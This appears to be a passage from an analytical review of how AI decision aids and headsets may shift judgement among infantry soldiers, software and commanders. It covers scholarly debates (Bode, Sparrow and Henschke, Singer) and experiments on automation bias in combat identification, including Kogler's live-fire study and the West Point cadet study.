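That argument depends on whether people use the time they save to think or to act sooner and more often. Kahn and colleagues write that in the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and that such software helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. At least some of the saved time evidently went into acting faster. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, however, argues that targeting is still a command process, in which commanders decide what risks are acceptable. But commanders can have that authority without having enough time to use it.

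A more serious objection is that Goldfarb and Lindsay count much of what soldiers call judgement as prediction. Under their definition, software that determines whether a man on a roof is a gunman supplies missing information and takes no judgement from anyone. But the operational judgement armies need includes working out what the situation is. In a firefight that may be most of the job, because the rules of engagement have already settled much of the rest. Once a soldier knows that the man is shooting at his squad, there is often little left to decide. Goldfarb and Lindsay could therefore be right by their own definition even if the soldier loses most of what he used to decide.

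Goldfarb and Lindsay have a good answer to part of this. Predictions in war depend on poor data, and the enemy has an incentive to make the data worse. If software learns to recognise rifles, gunmen will carry them under blankets. Somebody on the spot then has to notice that the signs the software relies on no longer mean what they did last week. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect soldiers at the front to judge whether the data behind a prediction are reliable, and they think a corporal may have to be "a talented hacker" as well as a tactician. This returns much of the work of understanding the situation to the soldier.

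Goldfarb and Lindsay give strong reasons to think that human judgement will matter more, but much weaker reasons to think that it will stay with soldiers. They warn that war may not supply the clear judgement that AI requires. They also say that automation is risky when goals are clear but data are poor, and give targeting error as their example. A squad with firm rules of engagement but a bad view of a rooftop is in much the same position.

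### Judgement passes to the system by small steps

In the opposing view, judgement can shift to the system even if no army puts software in command. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* compares the human to a conductor who stays on the podium while others increasingly set the tempo, the score and the cues. Each change to how people frame, speed up or carry out a decision may look harmless, but together these changes may leave the human with little to do.

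The political scientist Ingvild Bode has developed this idea most fully. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) argues that the usual question, whether a human is "in the loop", concentrates on the last step before an attack. A person who approves targets at that step may be "ornamental" if earlier steps have left nothing to weigh. Bode prefers to ask about human agency, the ability to make choices and act on them. When people work with AI, Bode calls this "distributed agency", because choices result from the interaction between them. It lies on a spectrum from more room for human choice to more influence for the machine.

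Armies tend to picture humans and machines each doing what they are best at. Bode objects that this division creates new weaknesses, because people are bad at staying alert while they monitor a machine. Networks add to the problem, because a decision may pass through several people and programs. For example, software might pick 50 of 1,000 drone images for an analyst, who passes five to a company, which then sends a squad to one rooftop. Everyone in this chain chooses freely, but the software has discarded 95% of the images before any human sees them.

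At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in June 2026, Bode described more exactly how human control becomes empty (Bode, 2026, *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*). Under "nominal human control", people appear to perform important legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so. The definition is useful because an army can check each of these three conditions separately. A squad leader could have ten seconds, which is plenty in a firefight, but no information except the box on the display.

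Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, apply similar reasoning to the planning of attacks. They dispute the common belief that advisory software is harmless because it only augments human decisions. Citing reports about Israel's systems in Gaza, they argue that such software increasingly identifies, selects and nominates targets. Biased thinking, system errors and speed can weaken the human's check on the result. They think this could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences, even though a person still approves every strike.

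Sparrow and Henschke (2023) make the boldest prediction, which directly concerns infantry. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, they expect machines to direct the humans in many teams. The defence analyst Paul Scharre had popularised the "centaur", a team in which a human head directs a strong mechanical body. The minotaur, with a bull's head and a man's body, reverses those roles. AI has advanced faster at mental work than robots have at physical work. A computer can rank targets, but people are still needed to climb through a ruined building or load a gun in the mud. In Amazon's warehouses, software already tells workers what to collect and where to find it.

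Sparrow and Henschke then explain how this could happen in an infantry squad. In a request to industry for IVAS, the cancelled headset programme, the US Army had listed target detection, "AI tactical predictions" and a digital battlefield assistant among the features that interested it. At first such software only advises. Soldiers learn that it is usually right and stop questioning it. It also draws on drones and sensors that they can't see, so overruling it may be a mistake even when it contradicts what is in front of them. Once the software performs well enough, a soldier who insists on his own judgement endangers the rest of the squad. The advice then acquires "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders". That last step seems plausible, because a squad leader who loses a soldier will find it easier to defend having followed the software than having overruled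 it.

Rapid combat also shifts judgement towards the system, because an army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. This would give armies a reason to accept machine direction even if no officer wanted it.

Pfaff gives another reason to expect deference, although the monograph argues for designs that preserve human judgement. If software labels a shape as a tank, a person can check the image, but nobody can check a recommended plan in advance. Even the outcome may not show whether the advice was good, since a failed plan may have been the best one available. Soldiers could therefore learn from experience when to distrust target marks, but would find it much harder to learn when to distrust tactical advice.

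Soldiers, however, often ignore equipment they dislike, and nobody defers to a headset that makes them sick, as IVAS did. Sparrow and Henschke's sequence also requires software that is reliably better than a squad leader at reading a fight, and no army has shown that it has such software in a headset. Kahn and colleagues regard over-reliance as human error, unless procedures tell operators to follow the software without thinking. On that account, judgement doesn't pass to the system, because operators either neglect to use their judgement or other people order them not to.

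Defenders of the small-steps view can reply that judgement can shift to the software even if it is no better than the soldiers, as long as they believe it is better or have no time to find out. They can add that it matters little whether the result is called human error if a different mark would have led the squad to shoot a different man. This argument is a persuasive account of how judgement could shift, but it cannot establish on its own how often that happens.

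### Judgement moves to other people

Sparrow and Henschke concede that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the team. If an AI squad leader takes orders from a human captain, the squad works for a machine within a company that works for a person. This allows for the third view, that the judgement the soldier loses passes to another human.

The theorists of network-centric warfare expected soldiers to gain more say over operational decisions. David Alberts and Richard Hayes made this case in *Power to the Edge* (2003), a book from a Pentagon research programme on command. Armies used to send information up the chain and orders down it, partly because few people could see the whole picture. A network can show that picture to everyone. People at the "edge", where the organisation meets the enemy and the terrain, can combine it with what they see for themselves. If they also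 understand the commander's aims, they can coordinate with each other without waiting for instructions. The theorists call this self-synchronisation. For example, two squads that see each other on the map could agree that one will fire while the other moves, without the platoon leader arranging it. Senior officers would set goals and conditions instead of directing moves.

The political scientist P. W. Singer saw the same networks and expected the reverse. In "Tactical Generals" (2009), Singer described a four-star general who spent two hours watching video from a drone, ordered a strike on a compound and chose the size of the bomb. The link that gives a squad the big picture also lets senior officers watch a small action and speak to the people in it. Because these officers have more experience and are responsible for the consequences, many will find it hard to stay silent.

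Both sides can appeal to the "strategic corporal", General Charles Krulak's term for a junior leader whose actions have large political effects. Goldfarb and Lindsay take the idea as a reason to cultivate judgement in junior ranks. But a general who fears that a corporal's mistake could cause an international scandal has an equally good reason to take the decision away from him.

The best objection to Singer's prediction is that an infantry battalion has about 27 rifle squads, and no commander can follow 27 video feeds. A general who spends two hours on one compound is neglecting everything else. Automatic reporting weakens this objection because a contact report shows the commander which squad to look at, just when intervening is most tempting. False alarms would help protect the squads' independence, because a commander who keeps finding nothing will stop looking.

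One objection to Alberts and Hayes is that information doesn't confer authority, so a squad that sees everything may still have to ask permission. Their defenders can point to US Army doctrine, which, in words Pfaff quotes, already favours "subordinate decision making and decentralized execution". But the doctrine describes how officers should behave, and an officer can know it without following it, as Singer's general presumably did.

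Goldfarb and Lindsay offer a way to reconcile the two predictions. If somebody can specify in advance what to do in each case, one judgement can govern many situations, and leaders have an incentive to make it themselves. If the right action depends on details nobody can list beforehand, more people have to judge, and decisions spread down the hierarchy. They compare this to medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment and others, such as diabetes, require a doctor to consider the particular patient. In a soldier system, "report gunfire to the company" is easy to specify, but "clear the house or go round it" isn't. The same headset could centralise the first decision and leave the second to the squad.

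Specifying a decision in advance also gives power to the staff who write procedures, choose training data and set thresholds. Kahn and colleagues interpret Lavender, Israeli software that searched databases of suspected fighters and recommended targets, in roughly this way. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. Dorsey and Bo, by contrast, see the same family of systems as a threat to meaningful human involvement. Both could be right, because a commander may decide how much certainty is enough and the operator may then have little chance to question any particular name.

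Critics can object that choosing a threshold is not the same as judging a person. Whoever set the confidence threshold at 80% knew nothing about the man on the roof. If the soldier defers to the mark, nobody has judged that man, and the judgement has disappeared instead of moving. The natural reply is that armies have always made judgements in advance. Rules of engagement also settle cases their drafters never saw, and few people think this removes human judgement from war.

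The reply works only if somebody made the choice deliberately and had the authority to make it. A commander issues rules of engagement, and soldiers know roughly what is in them. But when an automatic search set the threshold in the Brazilian Navy's fall detector, nobody weighed a missed casualty against a wasted rescue. An army that sets thresholds this way can't claim that the judgement now belongs to its engineers. Bode's proposals would help, since they include ways for users to challenge a system's output and report problems to the people responsible for earlier stages. A platoon that kept getting false alarms could then get someone to reconsider the threshold, though probably not during the patrol.

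### Whether a shift would be harmful

Where judgement ends up is a separate question from whether it should end up there. Someone could agree with Bode that software increasingly shapes decisions and welcome this because human soldiers make terrible mistakes.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, the best-known defender of machines on these grounds, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than people do, and that this would be a reason to use them. He compared robots with how soldiers actually behave, not how they ought to. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear or revenge, whereas Arkin argued that a robot has no such emotions and can hold its fire until it has positively identified the target, because it does not need to protect itself.

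Only part of this argument applies to a headset. The soldier wearing it can still die, so he can't wait for certainty as readily as a robot could. The software can offer an assessment that fear hasn't distorted, such as a message that the man on the roof seems to be holding a broom. This would help only if the software were accurate under fire and the soldier paid attention to it, and the argument from fear doesn't establish either.

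Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues (2023), in *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military*, make a more modest case. They think the debate has concentrated too much on autonomous weapons and neglected what AI could do for military decision-making as a whole. Refusing useful help also harms people. If software would have warned a commander of civilians in a building, somebody should have to defend the choice to leave it switched off. Meerveld and colleagues ask armies to consider the strengths and weaknesses of both humans and machines, so they are arguing for AI as support, which doesn't commit them to letting it command.

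Sparrow and Henschke come closer to accepting command by machines. They think it could prevent friendly fire, expose soldiers to less danger and help a just side win. They consider the Kantian worry that a machine can't respect the people it sends to die, and so treats them merely as tools, and the worry that people who must obey a machine are unfree because they live under a power that cannot give them reasons. They reply that human commanders also send soldiers to their deaths, often without explanation, and that soldiers agreed to this when they enlisted. This reply seems too quick to me, because a recruit who agreed to obey officers has not obviously agreed to obey software, and a captain, unlike software, can be ashamed of a bad order. Sparrow and Henschke themselves still sense that something would be wrong with command by machines.

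Better results would not remove Bode's concern about responsibility either. People may still treat the human in the loop as the one who decided, even if that person had little say. The scholar Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A squad leader could take the blame for a death that a threshold and a three-second window had made very likely. In the policy brief, Bode suggests that armies map where the balance lies for each task and then decide what is acceptable, rather than reject AI. Bode expects machine influence to be less troubling in data processing than in nominating targets.

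| Writers | Where judgement goes | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb and Lindsay | It stays with humans, and more of them need it | Good for armies that have it, but enemies will attack it |
| Bode | Towards the machine, by degrees | Depends on the task, with serious risks in targeting |
| Dorsey and Bo | Towards software that nominates targets | Harmful to oversight and legal compliance |
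| Sparrow and Henschke | To machines that direct soldiers | Troubling, but perhaps justified |
| Arkin | To robots, if they prove able | Good where they obey the law better than soldiers |
| Meerveld and colleagues | Humans decide with much more help | Good, and neglecting it is irresponsible |
| Alberts and Hayes | Down to small units | Good |
| Singer | Up to senior officers | Mostly bad |
| Kahn and colleagues | It stays with users, unless procedures remove it | Depends on training and procedures |

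### The facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as whether a machine should be allowed to order a person into danger, and no experiment will settle them. But the predictions about where judgement ends up also depend on factual claims, which evidence can support or undermine.

1. Do soldiers follow the system when it is wrong? Sparrow and Henschke's sequence requires that they usually do. Goldfarb and Lindsay need soldiers who can recognise a prediction based on bad data. The useful comparison is between soldiers who receive a wrong mark and similar soldiers who receive none.

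2. Does automated sensing decide what soldiers notice? If the claim about attention is right, soldiers with less to sort through should also notice more of what the software leaves unmarked. If Bode is right about vigilance, they should find marked targets faster and miss more of the others.

3. Do automatic reports change who decides? Alberts and Hayes would expect squads with a shared picture to act more often without asking. Singer would expect more orders from above, and more detailed ones, soon after a report arrives. Both effects could occur in the same battalion, for different kinds of decision.

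4. Who decides when the system picks the target or times the shot? A human may approve every engagement and still lack the time or information to refuse one. It also matters whether a commander deliberately chose the settings that produced the target, as Kahn and colleagues believe happened with Lavender, or whether nobody did.

5. Can training and display design keep soldiers' trust in line with the system's reliability? Kahn and colleagues treat over-reliance largely as a matter of training, which would make much of the loss of judgement avoidable. If well-trained soldiers with well-designed displays still follow wrong marks under pressure, armies will have to limit what the software may recommend, or give soldiers more time to refuse it.

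## Whether soldiers follow the system when it is wrong

A system's output can mislead a soldier without being false. Devices that identify friendly troops, for example, have only two outputs, and one of them is easy to misread.

Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, describes a combat identification system that the US Army was developing for infantry. A soldier aims at a figure, and a laser on the rifle sends a coded query. If the figure is wearing a working transponder, a helmet radio that answers such queries, the shooter gets the signal "friend". If no valid answer comes back, the shooter gets "unknown". The device has no signal for "enemy" because it cannot identify one. An "unknown" figure may be an enemy, a civilian, an ally whose army uses other equipment, or a friend with a flat battery.

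### What "unknown" means

Suppose the device recognises 90% of friends and never mistakes an enemy for a friend, and that no civilians are present. If 50 of 100 contacts are friends, the device recognises 45 of them and labels the other five, along with all 50 enemies, as "unknown". An "unknown" is then a friend 5 times in 55, or about 9% of the time. If 80 of the 100 contacts are friends, perhaps because two other friendly squads are clearing the same street, the device labels eight friends and 20 enemies as "unknown", and the chance that an "unknown" is a friend rises to 8 in 28, or about 29%.

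If f is the share of contacts that are friends and r is the share of friends that the device recognises, the general rule is:

P(friend | unknown) = f(1 − r) / [f(1 − r) + (1 − f)]

| Friends the device recognises | Chance that an "unknown" is a friend, if half of contacts are friends | The same chance, if 80% of contacts are friends |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 4% |
| 90% | 9% | 29% |
| 60% | 29% | 62% |

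Kogler cites an estimate of nearly 99% for the Army's hardware but expects a lower figure in combat, where transponders break, batteries run out and allies may not carry the equipment.

How cautious a soldier should be about an "unknown" signal therefore depends on who is around him. Suppose again that he should be more than 90% sure before he fires, and that his device recognises 90% of friends. If he knows that half of his contacts are friends and the rest are enemies, he can be 91% sure that an "unknown" is an enemy, which is just enough. If 80% are friends, he can be only 71% sure and should wait until he learns more. Civilians make the signal even less reliable because they also come up as "unknown". Among 50 friends, 20 enemies and 30 civilians, 55 contacts come up as "unknown", and only 20 of those, or 36%, are enemies.

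The soldier can usually see something of the figure too, so he rarely has to rely on the signal alone. But he also needs a rough idea of how many friends and civilians are nearby. The device doesn't supply this, so he has to judge it himself, and he may not realise that.

Some evidence suggests that people adjust their caution. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, asked people to play an infantryman in a simulation and shoot only enemies. The players demanded much more evidence before firing when the appearance or behaviour of friendly figures became less predictable, and slightly less when enemies became less predictable. Their ability to tell the two sides apart stayed the same. This is encouraging, but the players were reacting to how the figures looked and moved. A soldier who hears "unknown" has to react to the number of friends in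 the area, which is much harder to see.

### Soldiers firing with an imperfect aid

Kogler tested the friend-identification idea with live ammunition. Twelve military police soldiers fired M16 rifles at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. Each run had five friendly targets in standard Army camouflage and ten enemy targets in a tiger-stripe pattern. Each target stayed up for three or four seconds unless a soldier hit it. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, and the 2% goggles made the scene about as dark as dusk. A switch on the rifle simulated the query, and a headset answered "friend" or "unknown". The soldiers did some runs with no aid, some with an aid that recognised every friend, and some with an aid that recognised only three of the five. Kogler told them beforehand which to expect.

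In the darkest goggles, the soldiers shot at 41 of 60 friends without an aid, 17 with the imperfect aid and none with the perfect one. With the perfect aid, nobody shot at a friend in the other goggles either. The aid didn't slow the soldiers down. With the aid, they took 3.3 seconds on average to fire at an enemy, compared with 3.4 seconds without it, although the query alone took 1.9 seconds. They failed to engage about one enemy in ten, with or without the aid.

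Kogler concluded that soldiers who could not see well relied on the imperfect aid and shot friendly targets because it had returned "unknown". The soldiers' own accounts fit this. With the clearest goggles, they said they based about half of their decisions on what they saw, and with the darkest, less than a fifth. But they also shot many friendly targets when they had no aid, so the shootings after a wrong "unknown" don't show that the "unknown" caused them.

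In Kogler's study, the imperfect aid failed to recognise two friends per run, or 24 across the twelve soldiers for each type of goggles. The results for each soldier show that none shot at more than two friends in any run with this aid, so it seems likely that the friends they shot at were the ones it had failed to recognise.

| Light through the goggles | Friends shot at, no aid | Unrecognised friends shot at, imperfect aid |
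|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 of 60 (33%) | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| 10% | 22 of 60 (37%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| 2% | 41 of 60 (68%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |

With the clearest and darkest goggles, a friend the aid had missed was hardly more likely to be shot at than a friend in a run with no aid. The gap in the middle row amounts to about three targets. Some increase would have been reasonable, because only two of the twelve "unknown" targets in each run were friends, compared with a third of all targets. Across all the goggles, the imperfect aid cut the number of friends shot at from 83 to 38.

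The experiment is therefore good evidence that poor vision leads soldiers to shoot friends and that soldiers obey a "friend" signal. It is much weaker evidence that a wrong "unknown" signal overrides what soldiers can see, though with only twelve soldiers it can't rule out a modest effect.

That obedience could itself be a weakness. In Kogler's runs, "friend" was always correct, but if an enemy had worn a captured helmet with a working transponder, the soldiers would probably have let him go.

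### Advice in laboratories and simulators

Kogler was following up a laboratory experiment that had found more over-reliance. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), Dzindolet and colleagues showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, and asked whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, and others had an automated aid that was correct about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The rate of misuse, meaning too much reliance on the aid, was 27%, and the rate of disuse, meaning too little, was 13%. Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability.

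The students seem to have relied on a poor aid much as they did on a good one, which suggests their reliance was poorly calibrated. But the soldiers were hidden, so a student who agreed when the aid wrongly indicated that a slide was empty might have failed to find the soldier. The 27% therefore probably includes some mistakes that students would have made without the aid. The students also only had to detect soldiers, not decide whether they were friendly.

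In an Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study that came closer to real work, *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues put 22 trained Army drone operators in the simulator the Army uses for its Shadow and Gray Eagle drones. The operators searched a busy civilian area for a wanted person for an hour. Meanwhile, an aid alerted them to possible armoured vehicles, and they had to confirm or deny each alert before it disappeared. For half of the operators, 10% of the alerts were false, and for the other half, 30% were.

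The groups rated the aid about the same on the two main trust questionnaires. Operators may not notice when an aid is wrong three times as often, but the experiment was too small to say so with confidence. The pandemic cut recruitment short of the 34 operators the laboratory had planned for. On individual questions, however, operators with the better aid rated it as more consistent and were more willing to believe it over themselves when unsure.

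The operators came to the laboratory in the evening, after duty days of more than 12 hours. Surprisingly, the most tired ones distinguished most sharply between the good aid and the poor one. Their trust in the two differed by about 5 points, compared with 0.4 points among the least tired. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired people see checking an unreliable aid as one more chore and stop bothering with the aid. If so, exhaustion might make a squad leader drop a bad system sooner, which is the opposite of the usual worry. But the analysis split 22 people into six groups, so a few individuals could have produced the pattern.

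Wilson and colleagues also recorded how often each operator clicked on the targets the aid suggested. They did not report the results, so their findings are about trust, not reliance.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured what people do when a machine contradicts them. In two experiments, participants in simulated drone strikes had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in ambiguous images. A humanlike robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants reversed their identifications when it disagreed. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen had no effect, and participants trusted the most humanlike on-screen version only modestly more than the least humanlike. A headset without a face would therefore not obviously be safer.

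Changing one's mind in that situation isn't always foolish. Suppose a participant is 60% sure that a figure is a combatant and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time. If the robot then disagrees, and the two make their mistakes independently, the chance that the participant was right falls to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 27%

Given the 80% figure, the participant ought to switch, but the robot's random answers did not justify that figure. A soldier who reasons correctly from a false belief about his equipment can still shoot the wrong person.

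The largest experiment supports the idea that people rely on advice when they doubt themselves. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as tail shape, practised five times, and then judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most of these judgements, they received an opinion from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

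Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. After AI advice, the rate was 18% among those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly and more than 25% among those who had identified none. The average participant identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, while guessing would give an average of 2.5. Many participants were therefore close to guessing, and a guesser does no worse on average by taking someone else's guess, so their switching is a poor guide to what a trained observer would do.

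Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with a middling background in AI changed their answers after its advice 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident in the technology. These figures count both useful and harmful changes, so a lower rate isn't necessarily better. But among people who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI used its advice more accurately.

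People didn't defer to AI simply because it was AI. When Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as extensively tested, participants changed their answers most often for the human analyst, but they did so more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in testing. Some apparent automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice, as when riflemen accept a squad leader's word about a rooftop.

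### West Point cadets and civilians

None of this settles whether military people resist wrong advice better than others do. Kahn and colleagues tested that by giving the same aircraft task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They thought cadets might defer more, because fast-moving warfare rewards delegation and most officers are not AI specialists, or less, because cadets study AI and expect to use such systems in combat.

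The main count covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice, when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

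The last row gives higher rates than the third because it leaves out trials in which the advice was correct. The third row's totals of 516 and 1,592 include those trials, even though nobody could follow wrong advice in them. The advice was wrong about half the time, so leaving them out roughly doubles both rates. The last row's rates come from a regression by Kahn and colleagues on the 870 trials with wrong advice, which also adjusted for practice accuracy, attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI, age and sex. The margins of error, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, don't overlap.

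Cadets switched to the AI's answer in 8.3% of the cases where it was wrong, and civilians did so in 18.2%. These rates probably understate how persuasive the advice was, because there were only two possible answers and someone who had already made the same mistake as the AI could not switch to it. Cadets were probably right more often at first, which gave them more chances to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, but they still did so less often.

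The finding that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time is much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and an AI advised them in about 44% of rounds, which makes about 519 trials with advice. The reported count is 516, and the civilian total matches in the same way. If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

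The size of the result also supports this interpretation. If half of the 516 trials had correct advice, the cadets "rejected" it in 229 of about 258, or 89%. That rate would be extraordinarily high if it reflected distrust, but it is unsurprising if most of the cadets already had the right answer.

If the participants were right at first as often as in practice, the cadets made roughly 60 mistakes that correct advice could have fixed, and they fixed about half of them. The civilians made roughly 380 and fixed about a fifth. These are rough estimates, and the real rates could be quite different, because practice was untimed and used clear pictures. But the cadets may well have been better at accepting good advice as well as at refusing bad advice, and the published 45% would not show this. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's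 first answer.

### How far the cadets' result carries

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often, though they say they can't prove it. Their regression gives this explanation little support, because people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice once the analysis accounted for whether they were cadets. If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, it should also have protected well-informed civilians to some extent. That effect might have been too small to detect in 870 trials, and military training could also work in a way that a quiz about AI doesn't measure, such as teaching people to check before they commit themselves.

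The timing is also a problem, because the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots came into everyday use in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task was equally hard in both years because recognising a tail shape requires no knowledge of technology. That is true, but the experiment was about how people respond to advice from an AI, and three years of using chatbots that sometimes present wrong answers as certain could easily have changed that. Testing a new group of civilians now would settle the matter cheaply.

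The cadets were also much better at the task before any advice arrived, and people who can identify the aircraft have more reason to keep their answer than people who are guessing. The regression adjusts for this, but only with a score out of five, which is a crude measure of skill. It doesn't adjust for nationality, although the cadets were all at an American academy and the civilians came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a bonus worth 0.1% of the marks in a course, and those who volunteered may have been unusually careful.

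A larger gap is that the experiment could detect only errors of commission. Every round showed participants an aircraft to identify, so they couldn't miss one because the AI hadn't flagged it. The lower error rate therefore doesn't show that cadets would keep watching the windows that a headset leaves unmarked.

The cadets were also in no danger. They spent a median of 12 minutes on a survey, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Fear could make a soldier follow a wrong mark at once, or trust only his own eyes. He might also expect more blame for overruling the system than for obeying it. The experiments here provide no evidence for favouring one of these guesses over the others.

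Kahn and colleagues overstate the novelty of their West Point experiment when they call its results "the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population". Two decades earlier, Kogler had tested soldiers on a firing range with an aid that failed to recognise 40% of friends, and had described the outcome as misuse of automation. Wilson and colleagues had tested Army drone operators with an aid that raised false alarms. But Kogler's aid failed only by returning "unknown", not by identifying a friend as an enemy, and Wilson and colleagues reported trust instead of behaviour. Of the three studies, the West Point experiment seems to be the first to count how often military people abandon a correct answer because a machine contradicts it, and to compare them with civilians.

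However, the experiment's participants were future officers. An infantry squad consists mostly of enlisted soldiers, whose education and reasons for joining may differ a lot from a cadet's. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants and with officers later in their careers.

### When soldiers follow and when they refuse

The experiments disagree on whether people rely on the system too much or too little. Dzindolet and colleagues found too much reliance more often than too little, while Kahn and colleagues reported the reverse, although their count of rejected advice is probably inflated. More consistently, people relied on the system when they had little else to go on. Kogler's soldiers turned to the aid as their goggles got darker, and Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched more often when they had done badly during practice.

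That is sensible behaviour, but it means that soldiers check the system least when checking is hardest, such as at night, in smoke or at long range. Those are also the conditions in which armies most want the equipment. A soldier will probably question a wrong mark on a figure in a sunlit street, but may accept the same mark on a pale shape in a thermal image because there is nothing to check it against. By the definition used here, judgement has then shifted to the system, even if the same soldier would check it carefully in daylight.

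The type of decision probably matters too. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, compared reactions to advice from a robot and from a human. Participants often questioned whether the robot understood right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Those who agreed with its advice gave their own reasons for doing so, and none mentioned following it blindly. People can follow advice without admitting it, so these comments don't prove that the robot had no influence. But they suggest that a soldier might refuse to rely on software to judge whether a death is justified and still use it to identify who is holding a rifle.

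Rejecting a correct system can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. This is only one case, but it shows why an army can't solve the problem by teaching people to distrust their equipment.

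Soldiers with a headset might follow wrong marks more often than the cadets followed wrong advice, for two reasons. First, participants in the aircraft task gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. A headset can put a box around a figure before the soldier has looked at it, so he may never form his own opinion. Second, the advice in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time. An army would probably issue a more accurate system, and soldiers who are used to correct marks may be less prepared for a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more errors of automation bias with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

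Sparrow and Henschke predict that soldiers with long experience of software that is usually right will slowly stop questioning it. Kogler's soldiers used the aid for a day, and Wilson's operators for an hour. Nobody in these studies used a good system for months, so the results neither confirm the prediction nor count against it.

These studies also tested people one at a time. In a squad, one soldier may notice a wrong mark and warn the others, or each may assume that someone else has checked it. A convincing test would use infantry squads that had trained with a reliable system for weeks. Some squads would then get a few wrong marks at night, while others would see the same scenes without marks. The researchers would have to count the enemies each squad missed as well as the friends and civilians it shot.

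## Whether automated sensing decides what soldiers notice

A soldier can question a wrong mark, but he has nothing to question when the system fails to mark someone. He can judge every marked figure for himself and still not consider an unmarked attacker.

Marks could free a soldier to look around, because he spends less time searching for obvious targets. They could also keep his attention on whatever the software has picked out.

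### How a mark changes a search

Psychologists have a simple model of how people search among similar-looking objects. The searcher inspects one object after another and, on average, reaches the target halfway through. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, give the expected time as:

search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of other objects, T is the time to reject each one, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. A perfect cue reduces the total to a + T, because the searcher inspects only the cued object.

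In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, people looked for objects around a room, and one type of perfect cue cut the average search from 10 seconds to 5. The researchers estimated that looking at each object took a third of a second and the rest of the task took 4.6 seconds. On those figures, people without the cue looked at about 16 wrong objects before they found the right one, while people with it went straight to the right one. Those extra glances only waste time in a laboratory, but a soldier who skips them on a village street might miss a man with a rifle.

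In the 2023 experiment, 56 people searched a room containing 48 objects. They searched either without help or with one of three cues: an arrow pointing to the target, a small map of its position or a picture of it. For one group, the cue was wrong on 17% of trials. The arrow and the map shortened the search more than the picture did, probably because people with the picture still had to find the object themselves. But when the cue was wrong, people were more likely to follow the most effective one without checking it.

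### The target nobody marked

*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, is the best-known evidence that marking some things on a display makes people miss others. Eight civilians and eight Army personnel played scouts in a room whose walls showed hilly terrain. They looked for tanks, soldiers and land mines through glasses that simulated a helmet display. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, but never towards the soldiers. Once a marked target came into view, a lock-on symbol replaced the arrow.

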